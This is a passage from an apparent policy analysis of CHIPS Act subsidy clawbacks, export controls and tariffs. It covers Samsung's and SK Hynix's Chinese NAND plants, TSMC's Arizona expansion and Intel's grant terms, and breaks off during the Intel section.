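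Both companies are nonetheless upgrading their plants. Samsung aims to process 5,000 wafers a month of 286-layer NAND in Xi'an by December 2026 and 40,000 by December 2027, in a project code-named Monami. SK Hynix reportedly has permission to make NAND of up to 240 layers in Dalian, and may ask to research chips with more than 300 layers there. The companies confirmed that upgrades were under way and said they were consulting closely with Washington.

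These reports seem to conflict with the August 2025 policy. The department may have relaxed the policy for Samsung and SK Hynix, or the companies may be relying partly on tools they already own or can buy outside the United States. Reuters could not establish how much of the necessary equipment the department had licensed.

One reason for the upgrades is competition from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a NAND maker based in Wuhan. The research firm Omdia estimates that YMTC's share of the Chinese NAND market rose from 28% in 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's fell from 36% to 33.5% and SK Hynix's from 20% to 17%.

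The Expansion Clawback does not prevent the upgrades, because it measures capacity in wafers, regardless of how much memory each one holds. If every layer stored the same amount of data, going from 200 layers to 286 would give Xi'an 43% more memory per wafer, and going from 192 to 240 would give Dalian 25% more. Samsung told Reuters that it was neither expanding capacity nor building a new facility, which is close to the wording of the clawback.

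The next generation of NAND could get even more lenient treatment. Its makers produce the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then bond the two together. The Department of Commerce measures the capacity of plants that use this method in stacked wafers, so two wafers count as one. A plant with a recorded capacity of 100,000 wafers a month could switch to this method and build a new cleanroom for the additional circuit wafers. It would then process 200,000 wafers a month, but its owner could argue that capacity had not grown.

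### The dispute over Dalian

SK Hynix finished a second building at Dalian, called Mod B, in 2023 but never fully equipped it because the memory market had slumped, according to TechSpot's *SK hynix reportedly offers to build a NAND fab in the US* (2026). A memory specialist at the research firm TechInsights estimates that NAND prices have risen sevenfold since mid-2023, and SK Hynix now wants to fill the empty space with American tools.

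In October 2026, Reuters reported that SK Hynix had made US approval of those tools a condition of funding its planned American manufacturing. ChinaTechNews.com's *World’s most valuable memory chip maker to US* (2026), which recounts the story, attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. By November, the American project consisted of two Solidigm NAND plants in Marcy, New York, which would cost about $45 billion, and perhaps $100 billion over time. The company argued that extra production in Dalian would help pay for them.

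SK Hynix told Reuters, "No capacity expansion is being sought for the Dalian Mod B". The company is referring to the building, since starting chip production in an empty hall would add to its output. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, describes the company as distinguishing between installing equipment in an existing cleanroom and building a new facility. Washington appears to regard either as an expansion or an upgrade.

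Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August. At the first meeting, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary, seemed excited about the American plants and eager to find a solution. But in late October Kessler repeated that the United States did not want to send more tools to China for upgrades or extra capacity. By early November the department had neither granted nor formally refused the licence.

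The Treasury would also have to waive its restrictions on American investment in China before the company could buy the tools, and its officials said they would wait for Commerce. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on relations with China, expected the White House to decide. A tax deadline at the end of December added to the pressure on the company.

It is hard to tell how serious SK Hynix's condition is. The company made a profit of $26.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it could probably finance New York without Mod B. But it has enormous commitments in South Korea, and in October it suspended a plan to raise money by listing Solidigm on the stock market. Solidigm said at the end of October that it had not decided whether or where to build.

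### How the Expansion Clawback applies to Mod B

Press accounts of the dispute cover export licences and the Treasury's rules, but SK Hynix's $458 million award also makes it subject to the Expansion Clawback until December 2034. The chips made at Dalian have 192 layers, well above the 128 at which NAND no longer counts as legacy, so neither exception for legacy chips applies. The company must therefore show that filling Mod B is not a material expansion.

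Whether SK Hynix's Mod B counts as an existing facility depends on how the funding agreement describes the site. To qualify, a plant normally had to be "built, equipped, and operating" before the company signed. SK Hynix had built Mod B but not equipped it, though the Commerce Department may have recorded its planned capacity.

| How the agreement might treat Dalian | Result of filling Mod B |
|---|---|
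| One plant, with Mod B's planned output included | No breach unless new space or lines take capacity more than 5% above the plan |
| One plant, at the capacity it had when SK Hynix signed | Breach if new production lines add more than 5% |
| Mod B as a separate plant, or left out | Probably a breach, as a new plant, though SK Hynix could reply that it finished construction before the award |

The company's claim that it seeks no expansion would be entirely accurate in the first case. In the second, the empty cleanroom would not be a sufficient argument, because a new production line can cause a material expansion even in an existing hall.

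If SK Hynix had sold more than a fifth of Solidigm in the shelved stock market listing, and Solidigm owned the Dalian plant, an expansion there might have fallen outside the affiliated group. Deals between the two companies would still have counted.

In practice, export licensing keeps Mod B empty. If the department refuses a licence, even a generous funding agreement will not get SK Hynix the tools. If it grants one, the Secretary of Commerce would have to decide whether to reclaim the award because SK Hynix had used equipment the department had just approved. A Secretary who wanted the New York plants would be more likely to amend the agreement or waive repayment. Companies must comply with both sets of rules, as Crowell & Moring pointed out, but the difficult decision comes at the licensing stage.

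The clawback would matter more if SK Hynix could equip Mod B without American tools, because it could then be one of the few American limits left. A company needs no US licence for a machine that falls outside US export rules, but new production lines count as an expansion wherever the machines come from.

### The reported patent licences from YMTC

Reported patent deals with YMTC also test the Technology Clawback. In November 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had obtained rights to part of YMTC's bonding technology, Xtacking, through cross-licences, in which each side lets the other use its patents. 凤凰网's *400层闪存遇瓶颈，日媒称三星与SK海力士向长江存储寻求混合键合专利授权* (2026), a Chinese article about the report, says that Nikkei Asia relied on three unnamed people and that none of the companies has confirmed the report. In February 2025, a Korean newspaper had reported a deal between Samsung and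 YMTC, also without confirmation.

Samsung and SK Hynix have reason to want the patents. They traditionally build memory cells above the control circuits on a single wafer, and as stacks approach 400 layers, mechanical stress can damage the circuits underneath. Making the cells and circuits on separate wafers avoids this. YMTC introduced the method in 2018 and began mass production in 2019. Outside analysts who took its chips apart found that memory cells filled more than 90% of the area, compared with 65–75% in conventional designs.

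YMTC also has a strong patent position. The patent research firm KnowMade counted 119 published YMTC patents on this type of bonding between 2017 and January 2024. It counted 83 for Samsung and 11 for SK Hynix, the latter to the end of 2023. Samsung began mass production of its first bonded NAND in August 2026. If the reports are right, this is the first time Samsung has used a Chinese company's patents to make NAND.

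As a Chinese company, YMTC is a foreign entity of concern, so a licence for its know-how on a listed technology could breach the Technology Clawback. This applies even if the knowledge flows out of China, because the definition of licensing covers both directions. But the exclusion for patents expressly covers "cross licensing activities", so the deals are lawful if they cover only patents. An online copy of the code, CustomsMobile's *Technology licensing*, still contained the exclusion in December 2025.

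Such a deal could become a breach if YMTC's engineers shared know-how by explaining how to get good yields from the bonding process, or if the partners did joint research to develop the process further. Commerce would have difficulty detecting either, because both would take place inside the companies. The unconfirmed reports describe the subject of the deals loosely as technology, so it is unclear whether anything more than patents changed hands.

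A deal that covers only patents may help YMTC even though it reveals nothing secret. YMTC would receive fees or access to its rivals' patents and would have less reason to fear lawsuits from them as it expands.

China may restrict these deals more than the United States does. Downing (2026), in *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing*, reported in December that a draft Chinese rule would require a licence to export NAND bonding technology and some DRAM technology, though not finished chips or drives. The rule could eventually affect AI hardware more directly, since memory makers are considering similar bonding methods for later generations of HBM.

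### When a breach would pay

A simple calculation shows how strongly the threat of repayment should deter a company. A breach pays if

G > p × (A + I + R)

where G is the expected gain from the forbidden activity, p is the probability that the government enforces the penalty, A is the award, I is interest and R is any tax credit the government takes back.

SK Hynix can receive up to $458 million in grants, and Samsung up to $4.745 billion. In July 2026, SK Hynix's prospectus still described its grant as money it "may receive" on reaching milestones, so an early breach would mostly cost it future payments. The prospectus also mentions loans of up to $570 million, more than the $500 million in earlier official figures. The sum below leaves out loans because SK Hynix must repay them in any case and would lose only the favourable terms.

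A company that pays promptly owes almost no interest, because interest runs only from the final notice. A delay before that notice therefore makes the penalty lighter. At a discount rate of 5%, repaying $458 million four years after a breach is equivalent to paying about $377 million at the time of the breach.

SK Hynix said in 2024 that it would apply for the tax credit, which then covered up to 25% of qualifying costs and now covers 35%. Its Indiana plant will cost about $3.87 billion, according to NIST, so the credit could reach $1.35 billion. Samsung's grant covers 12.8% of its planned investment in Texas, which implies an investment of about $37 billion and a credit of up to $13 billion. These figures are upper limits because some of the spending may not qualify. They also assume that each company has already claimed the whole credit and that a breach triggers full recapture.

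The table shows how large the gain would have to be for a breach to pay.

| Company and penalty | Maximum penalty | If p = 10% | If p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, grant only | $0.46 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.23 billion |
| SK Hynix, grant and credit | $1.8 billion | $0.18 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Samsung, grant only | $4.7 billion | $0.47 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Samsung, grant and credit | $17.7 billion | $1.8 billion | $8.9 billion |

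SK Hynix would have to repay its grant only if the Commerce Department noticed the breach, reached a final finding and declined to waive repayment. If the department had a 90% chance of noticing a new production line, a 50% chance of pursuing the case to the end and a 50% chance of insisting on repayment, the combined probability would be 22.5%, and the company's expected loss on the grant would be about $103 million. These percentages are invented, but they show how much the possibility of a waiver weakens the threat. The tax authority would decide separately about the credit.

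The gain is harder to estimate. In the record quarter described earlier, SK Hynix had revenue of about $75 billion. If NAND still made up 22% of that, it brought in $16.5 billion. A plant that added a tenth to those sales would bring in $1.65 billion a quarter before costs, more than three times the grant and nearly as much as the grant and the Indiana tax credit together. Tools and staff would use up part of this revenue, and NAND prices may fall before the plant is running, but the grant alone would still be a weak deterrent.

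A company's gain from breaking the rule is also smaller than a plant's total profit, because the company can expand elsewhere. SK Hynix would save time by breaking it at Dalian, because Mod B already exists and could start sooner than a new building in South Korea. Samsung has less to gain because it can make 43% more memory per wafer at Xi'an without breaking the rule. Its penalty could also be nearly ten times as large as SK Hynix's.

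A 35% credit on the $45 billion New York plants would be worth up to $15.75 billion to SK Hynix and would bring its total exposure close to Samsung's. The Commerce Department could then worry somewhat less about later breaches. It would have much less protection if it approved the Dalian tools first and SK Hynix then delayed or scaled down the New York plants.

The formula leaves out the risk of a dispute over export licences, which is probably the largest cost of breaking an agreement. The company would still need licences from the same department every year for its plants in Dalian, Wuxi or Xi'an. If a dispute cost SK Hynix 5% of one quarter's profit at the early 2026 rate, it would lose about $1.3 billion, nearly three times its grant. The company would face this risk even if the Secretary waived the clawback.

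### How Commerce monitors compliance

The Expansion Clawback relies heavily on companies to report their own plans. They must also keep records for seven years of any significant transaction that expands a plant in a country of concern. Officials need time and expertise to check these records, but Reuters reported in March 2025 that the Commerce Department had laid off about a third of the staff in the office that runs the awards. The same month, President Trump created the United States Investment Accelerator, an office within Commerce that now oversees the CHIPS Act programmes. Its main purpose is to attract investment, which may make it reluctant to punish a large investor.

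GAO's 2026 audit is useful for judging whether companies build what they promised in the United States, but it provides little information about plants in China. The department's inspector general can also audit the programme.

BIS probably has better information about the Korean companies' plants in China than the CHIPS office does. BIS learns from the yearly plans what American equipment each company wants, and a large order for a production line would stand out. The two offices belong to the same department, so the licensing system can also provide monitoring for the clawback. It would miss equipment that needs no licence, and it does not help monitor joint research or know-how that passes between engineers.

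It is hard for outsiders to tell whether any recipient has ever lost money under either clawback, because the department does not have to announce a finding. Reports on the Dalian and Xi'an upgrades mention no clawback review of Samsung or SK Hynix. SK Hynix told investors in July 2026 that it believed its Indiana project met the CHIPS Act's requirements.

### Quiet deterrence or export controls

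Some facts suggest the conditions work without visible enforcement. Samsung is converting lines inside its existing plant, which the Expansion Clawback allows, and stresses that it is adding no capacity. SK Hynix is putting its large new plants in South Korea, lists the ten-year ban among the risks in its prospectus, and is asking for permission at Dalian before it acts. Companies that take a rule into account when they plan will rarely break it, so a lack of clawbacks would be consistent with success.

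The timing fits export controls better than the subsidy conditions. The controls began in October 2022, almost a year before the final rule and more than two years before SK Hynix received its award. Mod B stood empty from 2023 because of weak demand, not because of the award. When demand recovered, the company tried to fill the building but struggled to get tools. Samsung's careful statement about capacity would also suit an applicant for an export licence, since the department has said it does not intend to license expansion.

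The clawback may have been a tighter limit than export controls in one period, from December 2024 to December 2025, when SK Hynix had both a signed award and standing permission to import American equipment. Export controls then left the company considerable freedom to equip its Chinese plants, while the clawback limited new space and production lines. SK Hynix did not fill Mod B in that period, but this is weak evidence that the clawback deterred it, because the recent surge in NAND demand had only begun and the standing permission also had restrictions.

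Export controls therefore seem to be the main constraint on these plants, with the clawback as a backup if licensing becomes looser. Licensing the Dalian tools would test the clawback much better. SK Hynix would then have the equipment, the building and a strong market, and its funding agreement would be the only remaining obstacle to a larger plant in China.

Either decision would also affect AI developers, mainly through the price of storage. NAND is scarce, and data centre operators compete for it with makers of phones and personal computers. Blocking Mod B keeps additional drives off the market now, and the New York plants would take years to replace that supply.

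## TSMC in Arizona and the evidence on where AI chips are made

The clawbacks limit what subsidised companies may build in China. The US government also wants those companies to make leading-edge logic chips in the United States. The most important case for AI is TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona. TSMC has roughly quadrupled its planned investment there since it won its CHIPS Act grant, while the grant has stayed the same. Tariffs, customers and tax breaks could each explain much of the increase.

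### From $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC chose Arizona for its first advanced American plant in May 2020 and initially committed $12 billion (Faisal, 2026, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*). It announced a second plant in December 2022, four months after the CHIPS Act became law. The Commerce Department agreed on preliminary terms with TSMC in April 2024 and announced the final award that November. By then, TSMC planned to invest $65 billion in three plants, a total that AZ Big Media gives for the period before March 2025. TSMC has since raised its planned investment twice, by $100 billion each time.

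| Date | Plan | Announced total | Federal grant | Left for TSMC to finance | Grant as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | One chip plant | $12 billion | None | $12 billion | 0% |
| November 2024 | Three chip plants | $65 billion | $6.6 billion | $58.4 billion | 10.2% |
| March 2025 | Six chip plants, plus packaging and research | $165 billion | No increase | $158.4 billion | 4.0% |
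| July 2026 | About ten chip plants, plus packaging and research | $265 billion | No increase | $258.4 billion | 2.5% |

Including the award's loans of about $5 billion, federal finance covered up to 18% of the 2024 plan and covers up to 4.4% of the current one. Both plan totals are intended investment, not money already spent. When TSMC broke ground on its fifth plant on 4 December 2026, President Trump put the investment at $365 billion, but the company told Reuters it was still $265 billion.

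The table leaves out the tax credit, which could be worth much more than the grant. At the original rate of 25%, TSMC could have earned up to $16 billion on its $65 billion plan. At today's 35%, it could in theory earn $93 billion on the $265 billion plan, about fourteen times the grant. The real figure will be lower, because some spending will not qualify and the credit covers only plants whose construction begins before the end of 2026. TSMC's December ceremony came less than four weeks before that deadline, so the credit may have influenced the timing.

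### What Arizona makes now

Only the first plant produces chips, and it uses TSMC's N4 process. The later processes are N3, N2, A16 and A14, in that order. In the table, the company's targets come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and the equipment dates come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

| Plant | Process | Progress |
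|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | High-volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 | Structure finished in 2025; equipment due from late 2026; volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 | Equipment due from September 2027; volume production due by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | Not specified | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
| Fifth | Not specified | Ground broken in December 2026; no production date |
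| Advanced packaging | Not specified | Early construction began in 2026; no production date |

Apple, a large customer of the first plant, expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, for products including iPhones, iPads and watches. TSMC's wafer output is harder to establish, but Apple's figure allows a rough estimate of how many wafers its chips would need. If they averaged 100 square millimetres, a standard wafer would hold about 600 of them, and the order would take about 14,000 wafers a month. The chip size is an assumption, and smaller chips would need fewer wafers.

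AI processors take far more silicon. A B300 contains two dies (separate pieces of silicon) of about 800 square millimetres each, so a wafer holds enough for only about 30 processors. On these assumptions, the wafers that go to Apple could instead supply about 400,000 B300s a month, before defects and if enough memory and packaging were available. Moving a plant to Arizona is therefore weak evidence of how many AI chips it will make, since TSMC can sell the wafers to whichever customers it likes.

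Some of the wafers become AI hardware. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that TSMC had begun making wafers in Phoenix for Blackwell, the processor family that includes the B300. AMD has tested and approved Phoenix-made versions of its fifth-generation EPYC chips, which are general-purpose server processors. It plans to have TSMC make the sixth generation there on the 2-nanometre process.

TSMC cannot yet finish an AI processor in Arizona, because it has no packaging plant in operation there. Blackwell dies that need CoWoS packaging must go to Asia, mainly Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service expects Amkor, a packaging company with its own CHIPS Act award, to start production in nearby Peoria in 2028. SK Hynix broke ground on its HBM packaging plant in Indiana only in August 2026. For the next several years, a blockade of Taiwan could therefore stop the supply of AI processors even if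 their logic dies were made in Phoenix.

### How many AI processors start in the United States

Official figures give only a rough idea of where AI chips are made. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in December 2026 that American-made chips had met less than 2% of US demand when Trump took office and would meet half in the future, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand*. Both figures cover every kind of chip, and the second is a forecast.

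Trade data show that the United States depends heavily on foreign suppliers, but not where the chips were made. The country imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). That total would include a die made in Phoenix if it came back from Taiwan inside a finished server.

The United States probably still makes only a small minority of AI logic dies. A single N4 plant serves Apple, AMD and Nvidia, and it cannot make the AI processors that have moved to 3-nanometre processes. The American share could rise noticeably after the second plant starts in 2027, but by then TSMC will also have added capacity in Taiwan, and its customers will have begun to adopt newer processes.

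### Why TSMC kept adding plants

The grant cannot straightforwardly explain TSMC's original decision to build in Arizona. TSMC announced its first plant there in May 2020, a month before Senators Mark Warner and John Cornyn introduced their bill for $52 billion in chip subsidies, according to the legislative history in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025). TSMC may have expected federal help, but Congress had not yet passed a law providing it.

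The second plant is better evidence because its schedule moved in both directions. In December 2022 TSMC planned to start production there in 2026. In January 2024, with no award yet agreed, it postponed the start by at least a year and cited uncertainty about CHIPS Act funding as one reason. The target slipped to 2028. In December 2025 the press reported that TSMC had brought it forward to 2027, and an executive credited "AI-related demand from our customers".

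This suggests that late subsidies slowed the plant and AI demand accelerated it. The claim about subsidies deserves some caution, because TSMC was negotiating its award in January 2024 and had an incentive to tell the government that delay was harmful. Six months earlier, it had also blamed a shortage of skilled workers for postponing its first plant.

The later expansions came without any new grant, and the government and the company explain them differently. In March 2025, Trump said that chips TSMC made in Taiwan and sold in the United States would face a 25% tariff, and Lutnick credited tariffs with the extra $100 billion, according to CBS News. In a July 2026 announcement published by NIST, the Commerce Department attributed the next $100 billion to a trade deal with Taiwan. In the same announcement, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, thanked the administration but said the investment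 was "to support the strong multi-year demand from our leading U.S. customers". Fortune (2026) reported that he gave investors the same reason on that day's earnings call.

Both sides have a stake in their explanations. An administration that prefers tariffs to grants wants tariffs to look effective, and a chief executive does not want investors to think that politics decides where the company builds. Demand also explains only part of the decision, because TSMC could have met it by adding capacity in Taiwan.

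Revelio Labs' *Is the Chips Act Achieving Its Objectives?* (2025) tracked job advertisements at the main companies that received CHIPS Act awards. The US share of these advertisements rose after the act passed and later fell, while Taiwan's share grew, partly because TSMC was expanding there to meet AI demand. Job advertisements are a weak measure of chip output, and the analysis dates from April 2025, before most of the Arizona expansion. Still, the results make it harder to argue that AI demand alone draws plants to the United States.

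The most likely explanation is a combination of demand and trade policy. American customers needed many more chips, which made new plants profitable, and the tariff threat made Arizona a more attractive place to build some of them. By then TSMC also had a working plant there, with suppliers and trained staff. If the grant helped build that base, it also had an indirect effect on later plants, which would not appear in a table of awards.

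Taiwan's government has a policy of keeping TSMC's newest processes at home, and officials have described this as keeping plants abroad at least one generation behind those in Taiwan. The Arizona schedule fits such a rule. AMD already sells sixth-generation EPYC processors, which use TSMC's 2-nanometre process, but TSMC does not expect to produce 2-nanometre chips in volume in Arizona until the end of the decade. Its later A14 process is due to enter production in 2028, but there is no date for Phoenix.

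The same gap could arise without a rule, because TSMC develops new processes in Taiwan and needs its engineers nearby when production starts. Either way, the policy limits which process generation TSMC can use in Arizona more than how many plants it can build there. The Commerce Department could make the newest process a condition of an award, but TSMC could not bring it to Arizona without Taiwan's consent.

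The grant could have directly brought in at most roughly $53 billion of TSMC's investment, or 20% of the current plan. TSMC announced the first $12 billion before the CHIPS Act and the last $200 billion after the award, which was not increased. Part of the $53 billion would probably have come anyway, and the tax credit may account for some of the rest.

### Tariff relief as a rival to subsidy conditions

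In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. The tariff covers logic chips whose performance and memory bandwidth fall within set ranges. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) describes these ranges as a way to target AI processors without affecting laptops. The tariff has seven exemptions, including one for chips that go to American data centres, so it has barely affected the companies that buy most AI chips.

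The administration has said it may follow with a much broader tariff. It has also proposed a "tariff offset" programme with lower rates for companies that invest in American chipmaking, according to 황 (2026), *美 상무장관 "미국서 만들면 관세 없다"⋯반도체 관세 준비*. In September 2026 the rate, starting date and list of products were still secret or undecided.

It was also unclear what a company would have to do to qualify. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that Lutnick promised relief to companies that produce in the United States, while Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* refers to companies that commit to doing so. The difference matters a great deal for TSMC, which has one plant in production and about nine under construction or planned. If commitments were enough, companies could get relief for plants they had only announced, and the government would need a way to withdraw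 it if the plants never opened.

Taiwan negotiated its own deal with the United States in January 2026. The United States cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%, and Taiwan promised at least $250 billion in direct investment by its companies and another $250 billion in credit guarantees. The direct investment includes the $100 billion that TSMC had announced in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so at most $150 billion of it was new. If officials also count TSMC's further $100 billion from July 2026, other companies need to invest only $50 billion.

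The deal also includes a duty-free quota for Taiwanese companies that invest in American plants. In June 2026, Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, wanted to settle the quota and a list of exemptions before any broad chip tariff began, and hoped the tariff would come as late as possible (CNA, *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇*, 2026). A quota gives a company a direct reason to build. If each wafer of American capacity let TSMC import one wafer duty-free, for example, a new plant in Phoenix would also protect part of its output in Taiwan from the tariff.

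A tariff could involve much larger sums than any grant. A 25% tariff on the processing units imported in the first half of 2026 would have come to nearly $36 billion, more than five times TSMC's grant. This figure overstates the pressure on TSMC, because importers would pay the tariff, many of the goods contain other companies' parts, and buyers would import less. But unlike a grant, which is a single sum, a tariff applies to every shipment for as long as it lasts.

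Tariff relief may also come with fewer conditions than a subsidy award. A company that builds in Arizona only to avoid tariffs does not, by doing so, accept milestones, profit-sharing or the ten-year limit on expansion in China. If future plants depend on tariff relief and not on new awards, the Commerce Department will have fewer chances to add conditions. TSMC would remain bound by its existing award, and the tax credit would keep its own China limit. Congress or the president could attach similar conditions to tariff relief, but that would take a new decision.

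Tariff terms are less stable than a signed agreement. According to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026), the United States set a separate 10% tariff on some Taiwanese products in July 2026, and Cheng said the final rate would depend on an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity. A company that builds a plant to get tariff relief cannot be sure the relief will still exist when the plant opens. Some relief has already taken legal form, though on a small scale. *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff* (Chuang, 2026) reports that a 15% tariff on polysilicon, the raw material for silicon wafers, was due to start on 4 December 2026, with exemptions for chip-related companies that invest in the United States.

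Unlike grants to chipmakers, tariffs also cost AI developers money. In June 2026 the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that ending the data-centre exemption would cost the US economy about $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. It also expected companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. Its members would bear much of the cost, so the estimate is probably high. Even so, the exemption that protects American AI developers also removes most of the tariff's pressure to make AI chips in the United States. The Commerce Department had to report on the matter by 1 July 2026 but had published nothing by late August.

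### What the employment studies found

Bilge Erten of Northeastern University and Joseph Stiglitz and Eric Verhoogen of Columbia University have made the most careful attempt so far to measure an effect of the CHIPS Act. Their study came out as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in January 2026 and in the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*. It measures jobs because plant-level data on investment and output take years to appear.

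The three economists used a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in employment in places that a policy should affect and subtracts the change in similar places that it should not. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same path, the remainder is the policy's effect. They ran two versions with quarterly county data:

| Counties that should benefit | Comparison counties | Extra chip jobs per county | Increase | National total |
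|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 with any chip facility | High-tech counties with no chip facility | 110 | 12.7% | 16,390 |
| 83 with a chip fabrication plant | Counties with other chip facilities only | 180 | 11.8% | 14,940 |

The national totals are the extra jobs per county multiplied by the number of counties. They are close to the rise in total US chip employment, from about 185,000 before the act to about 203,000 after it. Erten and colleagues also found 136 to 203 extra construction jobs per county, but no clear effect on total local employment. The chip industry's main trade association had forecast 42,000 new jobs in the industry itself.

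The increase began in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the law, and was largely over by the time President Biden signed the CHIPS Act in August 2022. The economists think companies hired early because they expected subsidies. Justin Wolfers, an economist at the conference where they presented the paper, pointed out that many researchers would treat an effect that precedes its cause as a sign that the method had failed.

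Gabriel Chodorow-Reich of Harvard made a more detailed criticism in *Comments and Discussion* (2025). The comparison counties together never had more than 3,000 chip workers, so subtracting their change has almost no effect, and the result is close to the average growth in the other group. The public data also omit chip employment in counties with few employers, about a quarter of the industry's total. When he instead compared national chip employment with employment in other high-tech industries, chip jobs still grew unusually fast.

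Chodorow-Reich doubted that the act was the only reason for the hiring. The world had a severe chip shortage in 2021, and German chip employment followed a similar path to American chip employment once he removed jumps caused by the reclassification of factories. Verhoogen replied that the shortage became acute in January 2021, five months before the hiring began. Chodorow-Reich also suggested that both causes may have been necessary, with the shortage creating a need for more capacity and the promised subsidies bringing it to the United States. The later combination of AI demand and tariffs in Arizona is closely similar.

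Erten described another test that avoids some of these problems. The team compared counties whose chip facilities later received awards with counties whose facilities did not, so both groups had chip workers. Employment rose more in the first group, but by less than in the main results. However, the Commerce Department may have chosen companies that were already growing, which would weaken this comparison.

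The gains may also have been temporary. Pinelopi Goldberg, another economist who commented on the paper, noted that they had almost entirely disappeared by February 2025, when Intel was making large layoffs unrelated to the act. She argued that the act should be judged by whether the new plants produce chips, of what generation and at what cost. TSMC's first plant counts as a success on the first two criteria, but the job figures cannot show whether the act caused that success.

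None of this work estimates how much of the investment would have happened without the subsidy. Such an estimate would need convincing evidence of what TSMC planned to do otherwise, and the company has had good reasons not to disclose that.

### The money and the conditions

The employment study measures how companies responded to money they expected to receive. They made the extra hires in 2021 and 2022, before the Commerce Department had published its application rules, so none of them could have been obeying a funding agreement. The prospect of conditions might have made companies slightly less eager to hire, but the data cannot separate that effect from the attraction of the money.

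Delay is the clearest sign that the conditions had an effect of their own. Chodorow-Reich thought that requirements to recruit a diverse workforce and provide childcare had probably contributed to the long gap between the law's passage and the start of construction. Applicants also had to show support from state and local governments, which was an obstacle for some. TSMC's postponement of its second plant is consistent with this explanation, since each added condition gave the two sides more to negotiate, but nobody has measured how many months any single condition added.

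The construction milestones in TSMC's agreement should in principle have the opposite effect, but they have little force while the company is hurrying to serve AI customers. They would matter more in a slump, when TSMC might want to leave a finished building empty, as SK Hynix did in Dalian. Even then, TSMC would weigh the unpaid part of a $6.6 billion grant against the cost of equipping a plant it did not need.

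The government may also have used the unpaid grant to extract a larger commitment. In March 2025 Trump called on Congress to scrap the CHIPS Act, and later that month he told the new Investment Accelerator to negotiate better deals. But TSMC's plan had reached Lutnick's preferred level of 4% in early March, three months before he described that level to the Senate, so his standard may just describe the deal TSMC had made. TSMC also seems unlikely to have promised $100 billion mainly to protect a $6.6 billion grant.

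Two comparisons could separate the effects of the money from those of the conditions better than the current evidence does. The first is between companies that took grants and similar companies that claimed only the tax credit, which carries far fewer duties. If the grant recipients built more slowly or invested less in China, the extra conditions would be a plausible reason, although companies that apply for grants may differ in other ways. The second would look at companies before and after the Commerce Department removed workforce terms from their agreements in 2025 and 2026. Those companies kept their awards, so a change in their hiring or building schedules would be some evidence of the conditions' effects.

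## Intel's grant terms and their exchange for government shares

In November 2024 Intel accepted a long list of conditions in return for up to $7.865 billion, the largest CHIPS Act grant. Nine months later the Commerce Department dropped most of those conditions, and the government took shares in Intel instead.

### What the Commerce Department added in 2023

The CHIPS Act already contained the two clawbacks and a ban on spending grant money on dividends or share buybacks. Commerce added more terms in February 2023, when it first invited chipmakers to apply for grants. Its funding notice, NIST's *CHIPS Incentives Program*, required any company asking for more than $150 million to submit a plan for giving its factory and construction workers access to childcare, for example on or near the site. Commerce expected award details to vary by company.

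Profit sharing applied above the same $150 million threshold. Applicants had to forecast each project's cash flow over its useful life, and Commerce used the forecasts to decide how large a grant the project needed. If a project did much better than forecast, the company owed the government part of the excess, up to 75% of the grant. For example, suppose a company received $1 billion and agreed to hand over 20% of any cash flow above $12 billion. If the project's cash flow reached $14 billion, the company would owe $400 million, and it could never owe more than $750 million.

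The third addition concerned share buybacks, in which a company spends cash on its own shares, usually to raise their price. The statutory ban covers only the grant money, so a company can easily get around it by paying for a plant with the grant and buying shares with the cash this frees up. Commerce therefore asked applicants about their buyback plans for the next five years and favoured those that promised restraint.

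Critics objected that these terms would delay projects and raise costs in a country where chip plants were already expensive to build. Chodorow-Reich also thought the workforce terms had probably caused delays. Foreign chipmakers particularly disliked profit sharing because it required them to show the US government detailed forecasts. Critics also doubted that Commerce had the authority to impose these terms, since Congress had not voted for childcare plans or profit sharing.

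The department replied that childcare was a practical matter. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, argued that the industry could not find enough workers without hiring many more women. The notice also based the requirement on the CHIPS Act, which makes applicants commit to programmes that expand job opportunities for economically disadvantaged people. It described childcare as critical to that aim.

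Profit sharing had a different justification. A company that wants a large grant has a reason to understate its project's expected profits, but it gains less by doing so if it must later share any profits above the forecast. In the notice, the department warned applicants not to rely on grants to "enable outsized returns". The legal case for this term was weaker because it depended mainly on the department's general power to negotiate awards. But the companies most likely to object wanted the grants and signed the agreements.

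### Intel's agreement of November 2024

Commerce and Intel signed their funding agreement on 25 November 2024. The department had said its support would encourage more than $100 billion of investment by Intel. The grant therefore covered less than 8% of the cost, in the lower half of the 5–15% range that the funding notice gave as typical.

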